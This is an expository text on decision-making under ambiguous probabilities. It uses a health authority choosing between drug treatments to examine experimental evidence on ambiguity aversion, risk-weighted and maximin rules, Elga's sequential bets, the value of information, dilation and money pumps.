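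People often make choices that contradict one another. Someone might buy one combination of assets when a second is cheaper, and later buy the second when the first is cheaper. Nobody with stable preferences who prefers more money to less would make both purchases. Dembo and colleagues measure such contradictions by calculating how far they would have to shrink a subject's budgets to eliminate them. The score is the share of the budget that remains, so a subject with a score of 0.9 wasted up to 10% of each budget. They also score each theory this way, shrinking the budgets until the theory can account for all 50 of the subject's choices.

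| Theory | Subjects scoring above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Expected utility with equal probabilities | 28.6% |
| Weighted best and worst cases | 39.6% |
| Equal probabilities, without requiring expected utility | 44.8% |
| Whichever of the previous two fits the subject better | 50.0% |
| The whole multiple-prior class | 68.2% |

The weighted rule explains caution as a response to unknown odds. The theory in the third row treats all three states as equally likely but allows people to dislike risk in the way Buchak describes. The weighted rule fitted 42.9% of subjects better, the equal-probability theory fitted 44.8% better, and the two tied for the rest. The authority's risk-averse and ambiguity-averse officials therefore both resemble many of the subjects.

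The last row covers every rule that treats the two unknown states alike and never prefers a plainly worse chance of winning. A class this broad must fit at least as well as expected utility. To check that the improvement was real, Dembo and colleagues simulated subjects who treated the states as equally likely but made random errors. Allowing for ambiguity improved the fit more for the real subjects than for the simulated ones.

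Much of the behaviour was still inconsistent. Only 20 of the 154 subjects made choices free of contradictions. For 74 subjects, the behaviour that no rule in the class could explain was larger than the class's improvement over expected utility. A caution parameter fitted to these people's choices would partly reflect their mistakes.

On average, subjects were mildly averse to ambiguity. Under the weighted rule, the best-fitting weight on the better case was between about 0.35 and 0.55 for most of them, and typically just under a half. The authority would choose C only with a weight above 0.457, which is within that range, so copying the typical subject would do little to settle its choice.

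Copying the weight from the experiment would be unsafe even if the typical weight were far from 0.457, because the experiment cannot separate a person's weight from the range of probabilities they consider. Someone who puts 46% of the weight on the better case and thinks each unknown probability could be anything from 0 to 2/3 makes the same choices in the experiment as someone who considers only the worst case over a range of about 0.31 to 0.36. Given the authority's range for p, the first person would value C at 2.02 and choose it, while the second would value C at −1.2 and choose A.

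### Why people avoid unknown odds

Whether the authority should imitate people's caution also depends on what causes it. One possible cause is a failure to combine probabilities correctly. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an urn contains only red balls or only black ones. The chance of drawing red is 1/2, but some people value a bet on this urn differently from a bet on an urn with equal numbers of each colour. Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, found that this failure was closely associated with people's attitudes to ambiguity. Subjects who combined the probabilities correctly were also neutral about ambiguity.

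*Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) cites a 2015 experiment by Mohammed Abdellaoui and colleagues that found a much weaker association, which weakens the case for seeing ambiguity aversion as a mistake.

Another possible cause is suspicion. In a typical experiment, someone else knows what is in the urn, and avoiding a bet against a better-informed person is often sensible. In *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, Chen removed this difference in information while keeping the odds unknown, and subjects then preferred the ambiguous bet. C's developers may know more about their drug than they have published, so the authority has some reason for suspicion. It should respond by demanding the data, because this reason for caution disappears if the developers have disclosed everything.

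People's attitudes to unknown odds also depend on the kind of bet. They tend to avoid unknown odds when they have a fair chance of a gain, but experiments have often found that they prefer them when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely. For example, a person might win a prize if ball number 17 is drawn from an urn of 1,000 balls. An urn with one ball of each number gives a 0.1% chance of winning. An urn with unknown numbers might contain hundreds of 17s, and many people would rather draw from that one.

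This is awkward for an authority that wants to copy people's attitudes, because whether C involves a gain or a loss depends on what it is compared with. C's good outcome is 10 better than doing nothing, and its bad outcome is 6 worse than A. An attitude that changed with the comparison would be a poor guide to treating patients.

The way experimenters pay subjects can hide ambiguity aversion too. They usually pay for one randomly chosen decision, so someone who bets on red in one round and black in another has hedged. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, concluded that about half of their ambiguity-averse subjects treated the experiment as a single problem, which made them look ambiguity-neutral. Hedging is less of a concern in the portfolio experiment, where subjects saw the budgets one at a time and could not easily coordinate their choices.

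### Taste or error?

Savage thought he had corrected an error when he changed his choice in Allais's problem, while Buchak considers a person's attitude to risk part of what they want. One way to test these views is to show people the principle they have broken and see whether they change their minds.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested whether people follow the principles of choice they accept. They used six principles for choosing between lotteries with known odds, including transitivity and independence. Subjects first said which principles they wanted to govern their choices, knowing that the experimenters might apply a principle on their behalf. They accepted the standard principles about 85% of the time, but accepted deliberately absurd versions, such as reversed transitivity, only about 10% of the time. They then chose between lotteries, and often broke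 principles they had just accepted. When shown the conflict, they changed their lottery choice in 47% of cases, gave up the principle in 13%, and left the conflict unresolved in just over a third.

These averages combine principles with very different results. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and found that, for transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives, people were more likely to revise choices that broke the real principle than choices that broke its absurd counterpart. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that someone who picks an option from three would still pick it if one of the other two were removed. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for this principle, though the effects were smaller.

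Bayle and colleagues found no such evidence for the independence axiom, which separates expected utility from rules like Buchak's. This doesn't prove that people reject the axiom, since its violations may be too complicated for them to notice. But their paper also cites experiments in which people kept violating the axiom after reading Savage's argument. Calling ordinary risk aversion a mistake therefore goes beyond the evidence.

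The results are less favourable to minimax regret. Under this rule, the authority switched from C to A when a treatment it would never use became available, which violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Many people who make such a switch themselves seem to regard it as a mistake.

The evidence on ambiguity is mixed. In the experiment by Kuzmics and colleagues, one urn had 49 white balls and 51 red ones, and another had 100 green and yellow balls in an unknown proportion. Hedging by tossing a coin to choose between green and yellow wins 50% of the time, which is better than the 49% from betting on white.

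Some subjects watched two short videos before choosing. One explained why the coin gives a 50% chance, and the other pointed out that once the coin has landed, the chance of winning is unknown again. When the experimenters offered to toss the coin and place the bet, the share of subjects choosing white was 37% without the videos and 23% with both. When subjects would have had to imagine the coin, the share was 45% without the videos and 58% with both.

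Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that ambiguity aversion appeals to people on reflection, because they avoid the bet on white mainly when a better option is available. The difference between 23% and 58% is clear, but the rise from 45% to 58% could easily be due to chance. Among subjects who had to imagine the coin and saw only the first video, 27% chose white. Choices made "on reflection" depend partly on which arguments people have heard.

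Teaching people about ambiguity can also change how they choose when the odds are known. Jia, Furlong and colleagues (2020), in *Learning about the Ellsberg Paradox reduces, but does not abolish, ambiguity aversion*, set up lotteries in which the unknown odds always worked out at 50%, because each colour won in half the rounds. Subjects who learned this became less averse to ambiguity, but some aversion remained. They also took more risks when the odds were known, which the lesson gave them no reason to do. Some of them may have just become bolder, so a change of mind after a lesson does not prove that the earlier choice was an error.

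Some caution is an error on almost any view. *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox* reports an experiment with a representative sample of 708 Americans, 55% of whom preferred a bet with known odds to an ambiguous bet that always had a better chance of winning. For example, an ambiguous bet could pay out if two balls drawn from an urn of red and black balls are the same colour, with the first ball put back before the second draw. If a share r of the balls is red, the chance of a match is r² + (1 − r)², which is never below 1/2. A bet with a known 49% chance is therefore worse whatever the urn contains.

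The experiment suggests that misunderstanding was not the main cause, so these people may dislike ambiguity for its own sake. An authority that shared their attitude might choose a treatment with C's outcomes and a known success rate of 44% over one whose rate was somewhere between 45% and 55%. It would be giving patients a worse chance to know exactly what the chance was. None of the rules for ranking actions would allow this choice, and the authority has no good reason to make it.

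### Caution on behalf of others

If moderate caution is a legitimate taste, an official may follow her own taste when she invests her savings. But it is hard to see why her dislike of gambles should change which treatment patients receive. If a taste for caution should affect that choice, it should be the patients' taste.

The authority could ask them, although their first answers may contain mistakes. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) show people where their choices conflict with the axioms of expected utility and let them revise those choices. This seems better than relying on first answers. But the procedure points out only conflicts with expected utility, so someone who sides with Buchak could object that it presses people to give up considered preferences as well as to correct mistakes. A fairer version would present both sides' arguments.

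Patients will also disagree, as the subjects in the portfolio experiment did. This would not matter much if each patient could choose a treatment, but the authority has to adopt one for everyone. Buchak has suggested that anyone deciding for people whose attitudes to risk are unknown should, by default, assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. If r(p) = p² is reasonable, an authority following this default would choose A even if it knew that p was 0.6.

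The default protects patients from a gamble they might have refused, but it also denies C to patients who would have taken it. When p is 0.6, C is more likely than not to leave them 8 better off than A. Few patients would want the gamble if the bad outcome were death, so the default is easier to accept in that case than when the bad outcome is a few weeks of nausea.

Public bodies also have reasons for caution that are not tastes. A harmful treatment might make patients less willing to accept vaccines, for example. The authority should include that harm in the table, not in the caution parameter. If the loss of trust lowers welfare by one unit, C's bad outcome becomes −5, and the probability at which C's expected welfare equals A's rises from 3/7 to 7/15, or about 0.47. An authority that also gave bad outcomes more weight for the same reason would count the loss of trust twice.

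### Finding the flip point

The authority may never find an exact value for its caution, but it rarely needs one. It needs to know only whether its caution is above or below the level at which the choice changes. It can find out in four steps:

1. Write each action's score as a formula containing the unknown setting.
2. Find the value at which the two best actions have equal scores.
3. Translate that value into a question about gains and losses that people can understand.
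4. Ask which side of the value the authority is on.

With the weighted rule and p between 0.2 and 0.7, C is 3.2 worse than A at the bottom of the range and 3.8 better at the top. C therefore ranks above A if α × 3.8 is greater than (1 − α) × 3.2, which requires α to be above 0.457. Few officials have an opinion about whether α is 0.44 or 0.47, so it helps to restate the condition as a ratio. C ranks above A only if each unit of worst-case shortfall counts less than 3.8/3.2, or about 1.19, times as much as a unit of best-case gain. An official who thinks harm to patients matters at least twice as much as an equal benefit can therefore choose A without deciding exactly how much more it matters.

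| What the authority knows | Setting | C beats A if | In plain terms, compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| p is 0.6 | Exponent k in r(p) = pᵏ | k is below 1.66 | A loss counts less than twice as much as an equal gain |
| p is between 0.2 and 0.7 | Weight α on the upper value | α is above 0.457 | The worst-case shortfall counts less than 1.19 times as much, per unit, as the best-case gain |
| The same, with a best guess of 0.5 | Confidence ρ in the guess | ρ is above 0.76 | The guess gets more than 3.2 times as much weight as the worst case |

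The procedure also makes disagreements about caution easier to handle. Three officials who think losses should count 1.5, 3 and 10 times as much as gains would all choose A under the weighted rule. If they report the flip point with their decision, patients who weigh losses differently can see whether they would have chosen C.

When a rule has two settings, the flip point for one depends on the other, so the flip points form a line. Under the best-guess rule, the confidence needed to choose C falls from 0.91 with a guess of 0.45 to 0.57 with a guess of 0.6. An authority that is 80% confident therefore has to decide whether its best guess is closer to 0.45 or to 0.5, but doesn't need a more precise guess if it is clearly above 0.5.

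Officials should answer the question in step 3 before they learn where the flip point is. Otherwise, someone who already favours C can pick a weight that leads to C, such as counting losses 1.1 times as much as gains. Officials also still have to choose the rule, and the procedure doesn't help with maximin expected utility, which has no weight to adjust.

Some officials will find that they are close to the flip point, where a wrong answer makes little difference by the rule's own measure. At α = 0.44, for instance, C scores 1.88 and A scores 2. The difference for patients could still be large, because they will end up with 10 or −4 under C and with 2 under A.

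In that case, better evidence may help more than further thought about caution. If a new trial ruled out every p below 0.3, C's largest expected shortfall would drop from 3.2 to 1.8, and the flip point would rise from 1.19 to 2.11. The official who counts losses 1.5 times as much as gains would then switch to C, but the two who count them 3 and 10 times as much would still choose A.

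## Checking a rule against later choices and new evidence

The authority will usually choose more than once. New trials of C will produce results, and other treatments will come up for approval. A rule that selects a sensible option in each choice can still lead to a poor result over a series of them.

### Refusing a sure gain

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) imagines offering someone two bets, one right after the other. One bet is against a hypothesis and the other is for it. Each bet wins $15 if it is correct and loses $10 if it is not. The person knows that both bets are coming, cares only about money, and will learn nothing new between them.

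Accepting both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so refusing both is always $5 worse. Accepting only one can also be reasonable, since someone confident that the hypothesis is false would rather have just the bet against it. Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational person accepts at least one.

Anyone who maximises expected utility with a single probability will take at least one of the two bets. The bet against the event has a positive expected value if the event's probability is below 0.6, and the bet for it does too if that probability is above 0.4.

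Now suppose the hypothesis is that C's developers are right, with p between 0.2 and 0.7. Each bet then has a positive expected value at some probabilities and a negative one at others. Maximality and E-admissibility, which exclude only actions that the whole set of probabilities counts against, therefore permit refusing each bet when it arrives. Bewley's inertia assumption even requires it. The result is different if the person applies maximality or E-admissibility to whole plans:

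| Plan | Hypothesis true | Hypothesis false | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the bet against | −10 | 15 | −2.5 to 10 |
| Only the bet for | 15 | −10 | −5 to 7.5 |
| Accept both | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Accepting both is better than refusing both at every value of p, so the two rules exclude refusing both. They permit the other three plans, each of which is best for some values of p.

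Elga does not think this solves the problem. He imagines Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation she has just refused the bet against the claim, and in another nobody offered it to her. When she is then offered the bet for the claim, her beliefs and the consequences of each choice are the same in both situations. Elga concludes that rationality cannot require her to accept it in one and let her refuse it in the other. He adds that a bare rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors.

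The comparison with mirrors seems unfair. Sally can keep to her plan without breaking her rule, because the rule permits her to accept the second bet. If she lets her earlier choice decide between permitted actions, she will never carry out a plan that is worse than an alternative at every probability. But Elga is right that by the time she is offered the second bet, she can no longer identify anything she would lose by refusing it. A health authority is in a better position than Sally, because it can publish its plans and has to answer to patients for the combined result.

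Another reply is that a choice should narrow the set of probabilities. Someone who refuses the bet against would discard every p below 0.6, and would then have to accept the bet for. Williams's proposal for indeterminate questions works similarly. Elga objects that a person who could reasonably wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket would have to become confident of rain just by putting on the poncho. This objection is good when there is a fact to discover, such as how a disease works, because the authority's choices are not evidence about that fact.

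A stricter rule avoids the problem by evaluating every bet at the midpoint of the range. At p = 0.45, both bets are worth accepting, as they are under minimax regret. Elga objects that someone using the midpoint would have to value at exactly $45 a ticket that pays $100 if C's developers are right. If the evidence is too thin to support an exact probability, it is odd for it to support an exact price. This objection is weaker against an authority that uses the midpoint only to reach a decision, without claiming that the evidence requires it.

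In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue against Elga that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. In *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, Sud (2013) gives a rule that handles Elga's bets, but also constructs a more complicated sequence that is harder to handle.

### Looking ahead

A person who follows maximin expected utility and judges each bet separately will also refuse both, because the bets' lowest expected values are −2.5 and −5. Elga originally counted this against the rule. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga, 2012), he acknowledges that someone who looks ahead will take both. If they take the bet against, they will then take the bet for, because the two together guarantee $5. If they refuse the bet against, they will refuse the bet for too. Their first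 choice is therefore between $5 and nothing.

Buchak's rule gives the same pattern even when the probability is known, so imprecise probabilities are not the only source of the problem. At p = 0.5 and with r(p) = p², each bet alone is worth −10 + 0.25 × 25 = −3.75, so a person who considers each bet separately refuses both. The lecture handout *choosing from a point of view* lists both this rule and maximin expected utility among those that can require a person to decline a similar pair of bets.

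*On choosing how to choose* (Pettigrew, 2023) gives a simpler case in which plain maximin fails. A person chooses a sure 1 over a gamble that pays 3 if it rains and 0 otherwise, then chooses another sure 1 over a gamble that pays 3 if it stays dry and 0 otherwise. They end up with 2, although both gambles together would have paid 3 in any weather. Looking ahead would also fix this, but people can only look ahead to choices they know about.

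### Good's theorem and dilation

The authority can also delay its choice to gather evidence. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximises expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free evidence first. If Z is the report they will see,

Value of evidence = E[max over actions of EU(action given Z)] − max over actions of EU(action) ≥ 0.

The first term is the average result of choosing the best action after each possible report. It can't be smaller than the second, because the person could always ignore the report. Suppose p is 0.45, so that C is worth 2.3, and a perfect trial would reveal whether C's developers are right. The authority would then give C if they are right and A if they are wrong, for an average of 0.45 × 10 + 0.55 × 2 = 5.6. The trial is therefore worth 5.6 − 2.3 = 3.3.

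The theorem assumes that the person has a single probability for each event, updates it in the standard way, and keeps maximising expected utility. Without these assumptions, free evidence can look harmful.

Suppose a gamble with C's outcomes pays 10 if a fair coin lands heads and −4 if it lands tails. It is worth 3, so a person using maximin expected utility prefers it to a sure 2. Another event, independent of the coin, has a probability e that could be anything from 0 to 1. Someone who has seen both results offers to say whether they match, meaning that the coin landed heads and the event happened, or the coin landed tails and it didn't.

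The probability of a match is ½e + ½(1 − e) = ½, whatever e is. By the standard rule for conditional probability,

P(heads given a match) = ½e / ½ = e, and P(heads given no match) = ½(1 − e) / ½ = 1 − e.

Either report therefore widens the probability of heads from exactly ½ to the whole range from 0 to 1. Philosophers call this dilation. The gamble's lowest expected value drops from 3 to −4, so the person takes the sure 2 whichever report they hear. If they foresee this, they will pay up to 1 to avoid hearing the report.

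Kikuti, Cozman and de Campos (2005), in *Partially Ordered Preferences in Decision Trees*, work through a related example by Teddy Seidenfeld, in which a coin toss is part of a bet. Before the toss, the bet is worth at least 0.45. Once the person sees how the coin landed, the bet's lowest value drops to 0.25 either way, so they give up the bet for a sure 0.4.

Defenders of imprecise probabilities can reply that the wider range is correct. After hearing "match", the person knows that the coin landed heads if and only if the event happened, and they know nothing about the event. Someone who knew e was 0.9 would rightly become 90% confident of heads.

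This seems right as an account of what to believe, but it doesn't justify paying to avoid the report. To someone who knew e, the report would be worth between 0 and 3, depending on e. The person loses only because their rule makes them take the 2 whichever report they get. Gambling regardless of the report is worth 3 at every value of e. They can get this by deciding in advance to ignore the report, but they then have to keep to that decision when the worst-case rule requires taking the 2.

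Maximality and E-admissibility permit both the gamble and the sure 2 after either report. Neither rule gives the person a reason to avoid the evidence, but both allow the person to end up with 2 when a plan worth 3 was available. Elga's bets show the same weakness.

Buchak's rule can lead someone to avoid evidence even when they know every probability. In the vaccine example, an authority that chooses before the news prefers C, which is worth 4.96. If it waits for the news, it will choose A when there is no vaccine, and that plan is worth 4. It would therefore give up as much as 0.96 units of welfare to avoid learning whether a vaccine is coming.

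### What evidence is worth under each rule

An authority that doesn't maximise expected utility still has to decide which trials to pay for. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, defines the value of evidence separately for each rule:

Value under a rule = (highest score of any plan that can respond to the report) − (highest score of any single action).

Suppose again that a perfect trial would reveal whether C's developers are right, and that p is between 0.2 and 0.7. Giving C if they are right and A if they are wrong has an expected value of 2 + 8p. Under maximin expected utility, this plan scores 3.6 and A scores 2, so the trial is worth 1.6. Under the weighted rule with α = 0.5, the plan scores 5.6 and C scores 2.3, so the trial is worth 3.3. Maximality and E-admissibility give no single value for the trial because they don't score plans.

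Iskandar distinguishes this from a sensitivity check that calculates the ordinary value of the trial at each probability in the set. For the authority, that value is 8p when p is below 3/7 and 6 − 6p when it is above. It is 1.6 at the bottom of the range and 1.8 at the top, but reaches 3.43 at p = 3/7, where A and C have equal expected value. Iskandar proves that the lowest value of perfect information is always at an extreme point of the set, while the highest may be in the interior. An official who checked only the two ends would therefore put the trial's highest possible value at 1.8 instead of 3.43.

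The check shows when the choice of probability matters. If running the trial meant giving up 1.5 units of welfare, it would be worth running at every p in the range, but if it meant giving up 4, it would not be worth running at any p. At 2.5 units, the answer depends on p, so the authority needs a rule.

A trial's value under a rule can even fall outside the range from the sensitivity check. Suppose the only treatments are C and its reverse, R, and everyone must get the same one. Without a trial, R has the higher minimum expected value, 0.2. A perfect trial would guarantee 10, so it is worth 9.8 under maximin expected utility, but no more than 7 under any single probability in the range. If the authority can instead split patients equally between C and R, it can guarantee an average of 3 without a trial, so the trial is worth 7 under maximin expected utility too.

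Iskandar's main example compares standard care with a treatment that reduces the side effects of chemotherapy. Combining different assumptions about the treatment's effect, patients' initial risk and hospital deaths gives twelve probability distributions. Perfect information was worth about £329 per patient under the reference distribution, between £84 and £514 across all mixtures of the twelve, and about £189 under maximin expected utility. Which treatment was better also depended on the distribution. If research had to be worth £250 per patient to go ahead, an analyst who used only the reference distribution would have approved it without noticing that the evidence didn't settle whether it was worth that much.

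Iskandar also proves that under maximin expected utility, free evidence never has negative value if the available plans include ignoring it. Without that option, its value can be negative. Iskandar thinks officials have the option when they decide which research to fund, since nobody has to act on an inconclusive result.

The coin example shows that a report can leave a person worse off even if they are free to ignore it. By Iskandar's definition, the report about the match is worth 0, because the best plan is to gamble whatever the result. But a person who reapplies the worst-case rule after hearing the report should expect to lose 1. The definition therefore suits an authority that commits in advance to a response to each possible result, as many trial protocols require.

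### Money pumps

Someone whose ranking goes in a circle can lose money and end up with what they started with. In an earlier example, bracketing, which sets aside effects whose direction is unresolved, ranked X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X. Someone who has X would pay a little to swap it for Z, a little more to swap Z for Y, and more again to get X back. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

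A person who saw the whole series coming might refuse the first trade. Kollin and colleagues therefore consider a series that exploits people who look ahead. The person starts with X and gets up to three offers, which end as soon as they accept one:

1. Swap X for a slightly worse version of X.
2. Swap X for Y.
3. Swap X for Z.

At the third offer, they would take Z, which they prefer to X. Refusing the second offer would therefore lead to Z, so they would accept Y instead. Refusing the first offer would then lead to Y, so they accept the slightly worse version of X, even though they could have kept the original X by refusing all three offers.

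One response is resolute choice, in which the person compares whole plans at the start, picks one and carries it out even if they later prefer something else. For example, they could plan to refuse every offer. Kollin and colleagues doubt that this is justified, because at the third offer the person either acts against their own ranking or has to suppose that making a plan changed it. Elga's argument about Sally is stronger against resolute choice than against the permissive rules, because a resolute person may have to choose something their rule forbids.

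An authority with an incomplete ranking can also be exploited. Without Bewley's inertia, the rule of keeping the current option unless another is ranked above it, the authority could switch from A to C and then from C to N, giving up a sure benefit and getting nothing in return.

Włodek Rabinowicz's wise choice prevents this with a weaker commitment. A plan is acceptable only if the person would never have a reason to abandon it partway through, and no other plan that meets this condition has a better result. The authority may keep A, or switch to C and stay there. It may not switch to C and then to N, because A was available from the start. Once it has switched to C, it has to remember that it gave up A, but staying with C never goes against its ranking.

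### Dynamic bracketing

Kollin and colleagues use wise choice to protect bracketing from money pumps. Their dynamic version first removes every plan that would at some point require choosing an action worse than an available alternative when everyone's welfare counts. It then applies bracketing to the remaining plans.

In the series of three offers, X gives Ann and Bob a total of 4 or 12, depending on whether an uncertain event happens. Y gives 21 or 3, and Z gives 10 or 20. Z is better than X in both cases, so the person rules out any plan that ends with X or its slightly worse version. It is unresolved whether Y or Z is better for Bob, but Ann gets 1 from Y and nothing from Z. The person therefore refuses the first offer and accepts Y.

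The drawback is that dynamic bracketing sometimes overrules ordinary bracketing. If the only options were Y and the slightly worse version of X, ordinary bracketing would choose the worse X. Kollin and colleagues accept this because they want bracketing to add to the comparison of total welfare, not replace it. That priority is reasonable, but it means someone can't work out what to do at the first offer just by asking which of the two final results ranks higher.

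They also admit that the dynamic version may not recommend gathering evidence when it should. A donor who can't tell how bed nets will affect future generations sets those effects aside. A cheap study might settle the question, but a rule based only on comparisons that are already settled may give the donor no reason to pay for it. This is a serious gap in a theory meant for people who know very little, because more research is often the best thing they could fund.

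### Judging a rule by its own standard

A person who rejects expected utility may not be persuaded by a money pump, because it shows that a rule does badly in one series of choices, and the rule may make up for this in others. Pettigrew points out that weighing these results against each other is itself a decision under uncertainty. He therefore proposes using each rule to decide which rule to use. A rule is self-undermining if, by its own standard, following it is impermissible.

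*Choosing How to Choose* (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek, 2025) shows that rules allowing Allais's choices fail this test in some situations. Suppose a company has a 1 in 11 chance of going bust. A safe investment pays $1 million, and a risky one pays $5 million, or nothing if the company goes bust. If $5 million is worth twice as much as $1 million, Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² gives the risky investment a score of (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65 and the safe one a score of 1, so someone using the rule would choose the risky one.

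Now suppose they have to leave instructions with a broker. There is an 11% chance that the broker will face this choice, and otherwise the person receives $1 million. Telling the broker to choose the safe investment guarantees $1 million (Allais's lottery L4), while telling them to take the risk leaves a 1% chance of getting nothing (L3). The person prefers L4, so they tell the broker to choose the safe investment, even though they would take the risk if they faced the choice themselves.

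Maximin expected utility fails in a similar way. Pettigrew and colleagues use Ellsberg's urn, where only red has a known chance of being drawn (one in three), to set up two choices:

| Choice | Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | E | £10 | £0 | £0 | £3.33 |
| One | F | £1 | £11 | £1 | £1 |
| Two | G | £11 | £1 | £11 | £4.33 |
| Two | H | £0 | £10 | £10 | £6.67 |

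The rule selects E in choice one and H in choice two. But suppose a fair coin will determine which choice the person faces. Whichever ball comes out, a plan to pick E in choice one and H in choice two is worth an average of £5, and a plan to pick F and G instead is worth £6. Maximin expected utility therefore favours the second plan before the coin is tossed, even though the rule selects E or H once the person knows which choice they face.

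Expected utility passes the test if the person's choice doesn't affect which state occurs. The permissive rules partly pass. If someone is uncertain about a wide enough range of future decisions, both E-admissibility and maximality rule out picking at random among permitted actions each time. They then require the person to choose as if they had picked one probability from the set and used it throughout. Pettigrew and colleagues ask how much this differs from maximising expected utility with any probability that the evidence allows.

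Leaving instructions with a broker is an ordinary decision, and it offers the same chances of the same prizes as one of Allais's lotteries. Defenders of the other rules therefore could not exclude this case by saying that the rules are meant only for ordinary decisions, not for choosing between rules. They could instead propose a different way for people to update their probabilities when they learn which decision they face. Pettigrew and colleagues think this would work but would have serious drawbacks.

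A better defence is that the examples are contrived, since few people face exactly an 11% chance of one particular choice. Pettigrew and colleagues respond with calculations for Buchak's rule over a range of probabilities, risk functions and ways of being uncertain about future decisions. In each case, the person would do better by the rule's own standard if they followed a different strategy, such as using the same rule with a slightly different risk function. These calculations don't prove the result in general. The problem doesn't arise when someone knows exactly which decision they face.

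The test therefore matters little for a single choice between A and C, but it matters a lot for an authority that writes its approval guidelines before it knows which drugs it will have to judge. Passing the test also doesn't prove that a rule is good, since a rule that permits every action would pass.

### The price of passing

| Rule | Elga's bets | Free evidence | Deciding which rule to use |
|---|---|---|---|
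| Expected utility | Accepts at least one | Never worth avoiding | Recommends itself |
| Buchak's rule | Can refuse both if judged separately; accepts both with foresight in the example above | Sometimes worth paying to avoid | Can recommend a different rule |
| Maximin expected utility | Can refuse both if judged separately; accepts both with foresight | Sometimes worth paying to avoid | Can recommend a different rule |
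| Maximality, E-admissibility | Permit refusing both, unless applied to whole plans | Permit a bad response to it | Can require using one probability throughout |

Expected utility passes every test, but to use it the authority needs a single value of p, which these tests do not provide.

Under the permissive rules, the authority has to record its choices and let them limit later ones. This is a fairly light burden for an organisation that keeps files and publishes its decisions, since it never has to do anything its rule forbids.

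With Buchak's rule or maximin expected utility, an authority needs more than foresight. Foresight is enough for Elga's bets, but in the coin and vaccine examples it leads the person to pay to avoid evidence. To do better, the authority would have to commit to a plan and carry it out even when its own rule ranks another option higher. A law or a binding trial protocol could hold it to the plan, but officials would then have to explain to patients why they were giving a treatment that their rule ranks second on the latest evidence.
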